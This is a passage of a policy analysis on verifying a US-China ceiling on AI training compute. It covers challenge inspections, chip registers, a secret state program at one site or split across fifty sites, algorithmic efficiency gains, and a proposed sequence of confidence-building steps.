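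Either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of its own bases, because the agreement's Executive Council must approve inspections by consensus and would initially consist of those two countries. If the council approves an inspection, the host must give access within 24 hours. This procedure is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention's, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it.

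MIRI's own staff found that a state could also evade the agreement by collecting thousands of chips in groups too small to register and training one model across them over the internet. Their paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks and a new limit of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per unregistered group. The limit would nearly double the cheater's cost and require five times as many groups. These results extrapolate from smaller published experiments.

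A cluster at the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents draws roughly 16 kilowatts and is also far too small for satellites to find. According to the draft's commentary, clusters below 100 chips will probably be difficult to locate. The draft allows two years to register the smallest ones and relies on sales records and domestic police for much of this work. These give a rival little assurance when the government itself is hiding the chips.

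### A secret program at one site

Suppose the United States and China agree to a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, with cameras at declared sites and chip registers every 90 days. One of them then secretly assembles 116,000 standard chips on a 231-megawatt campus.

Satellites could give the earliest warning, because the state has to build a substation and cooling equipment before a training run. Analysts might find the site months in advance and still be unsure what it was for. A rival state could ask for an explanation or an inspection, but the state building the site could call it a command center and refuse.

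The next warning depends on where the state got the chips. If it took them from a declared data center, cameras and broken seals should reveal the loss. If inspectors had to wait for the next register, a run that began just after the last one could be 90% complete by then. Chips diverted at the factory would leave a gap in the production records, provided inspectors were monitoring it.

Old or smuggled chips might never have been in the accounts. MIRI's draft treaty estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. A standard chip has the peak speed of about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster would need the equivalent of 293,000 H100s. One million H100s would be enough for three such clusters, if an army could collect chips now scattered among many owners.

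Insiders could report the program at any time. In the earlier leak example, the chance of this was 39% a year for a staff of 500. Taps and chip security at declared sites would not directly detect the program, but they could show that the missing chips were no longer working there.

Given enough time, the verifier would probably learn that something was wrong, but it might not learn whether the campus was training or running a model until after the state had copied the finished model elsewhere.

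### The same chips at fifty sites

Now suppose the state divides the chips among fifty sites. Each has 2,320 chips, or about 5,900 H100-equivalents, and draws 4.6 megawatts. Satellites can't reliably detect sites that small.

| Evidence | Earliest warning | One site | Fifty sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power supply | During construction | Likely to find it | Unlikely to identify any particular site |
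| Cameras and seals | When chips leave a declared site | Strong | Equally strong |
| Chip accounts | At the next register | Strong for tracked chips, weak for old ones | The same |
| Insiders and intelligence | At any time | Fewer people to recruit | More people, but each may know less |
| Taps and chip security | No direct warning | None at an undeclared site | None at undeclared sites |

Researchers disagree about how much distributed training would help a state cheat. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that even the separate data centers would be too big to keep secret. This argument is more convincing for a company, which has to buy land and power on the open market, than for an army with dozens of bases. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* warns that new training methods could let developers do without large data centers.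 Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* reports that Covenant AI has used one such method in a real training run, Covenant72B. Nobody has publicly shown that the method works for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

Dividing the cluster could slow the run and would give the state more sites to protect. If the run needed 30% more computing, an increase that Scher and Thiergart think a cheating state could tolerate, it would take 130 days instead of 100. If each site had a 5% chance of discovery, independent of the others, the verifier would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. At 1% per site, the chance would be 39%.

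Finding one site would prove little by itself, because an army could plausibly use 2,320 chips for translation or weather forecasting. Inspectors would have to look for links to other sites, such as regular bursts of traffic as the copies of the model exchanged results. MIRI notes that a cheater could disguise this traffic, though an inspection might still uncover the connection. Tracking chips is therefore the best defense in the fifty-site case, since the total number missing is the same however widely the state scatters them.

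### When better algorithms halve the computing

Suppose researchers then find a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The state could use 58,000 chips for 100 days, or all 116,000 for 50 days. The shorter run would fit between two registers 90 days apart. Either run would use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is under the ceiling unless the two governments lower it.

At the threefold yearly fall estimated earlier, which the draft treaty's commentary also cites, the computing needed for a given capability halves in about seven and a half months. Over the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for developing verification, it would fall by a factor of 243:

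| | Original run | Half the computing | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed | 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips for 100 days | 116,000 | 58,000 | About 480 |
| Power | 231 MW | 116 MW | About 1 MW |
| Share of a stock of ten million chips | 1.16% | 0.58% | 0.005% |
| Sites of up to 4.6 MW | 50 | 25 | 1 |
| Chance of finding at least one, at 5% per site | 92% | 72% | 5% |

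Verification could therefore improve for five years and still fall behind. Progress may not stay at threefold, though. According to the same commentary, the transformer design behind modern language models alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Progress could also slow if laboratories stopped publishing or lost access to large experiments.

How much it matters that training gets cheaper depends on the agreement's purpose. If both countries keep developing AI, a model that was impressive five years earlier may give a country that cheats no advantage. If they have frozen development because models above a certain capability are dangerous, the same model remains a threat however cheap it becomes to train.

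MIRI's draft deals with this by restricting research into more efficient training. It estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to monitor many of them through interviews and employment records. But the commentary concedes that a project with only a few researchers could escape notice. A military laboratory would be especially hard to check, because its staff can't discuss their work with foreigners.

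### Steps that need little trust

Governments could begin with measures that reveal little and would still be useful if the next step failed. MIRI's draft outlines a similar progression from voluntary disclosures to tested limits. One possible order is:

1. **Incident notices.** The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. They could now define which incidents to report and how soon. This would give officials an established way to ask about a suspicious site before either government made a public accusation.

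2. **Declared totals.** Each government could privately state how many AI chips its country has, and later how many its armed forces use. The other side couldn't verify the figures at first, but it could compare them with imports and satellite evidence. They would also provide an opening balance for chip accounts.

3. **Notice of large runs.** Governments could start with company runs and add state runs later, without naming the site or purpose. MIRI's draft pairs such notices with confidential annual disclosures about important AI systems. A history of notices would help analysts recognize an unexplained rise in computing.

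4. **Records for new chips.** Factories could start recording serial numbers before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods that a later agreement could adopt, such as video inspections and audits of cloud companies. Every year of good records would reduce the stock of untracked chips and make a future cap easier to verify.

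5. **Trials at civilian data centers.** Engineers from both countries could install taps and meters at a site with no military work, then try to cheat them. They would learn how often honest operators set off alarms, which negotiators need to know before they decide what counts as a violation.

6. **A visit to an empty military building.** An army could let inspectors examine a new data center before it installed any secret equipment. Both sides could practice measuring rooms, sealing doors and counting servers. If that worked, they could try a cap on chips at a few military sites.

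7. **A ceiling on state training runs.** Governments could apply this first to sites whose chip counts alone rule out a violation. They could add larger sites once the monitoring equipment had survived attempts to defeat it, and they would need to review the ceiling at least yearly as algorithms improved.
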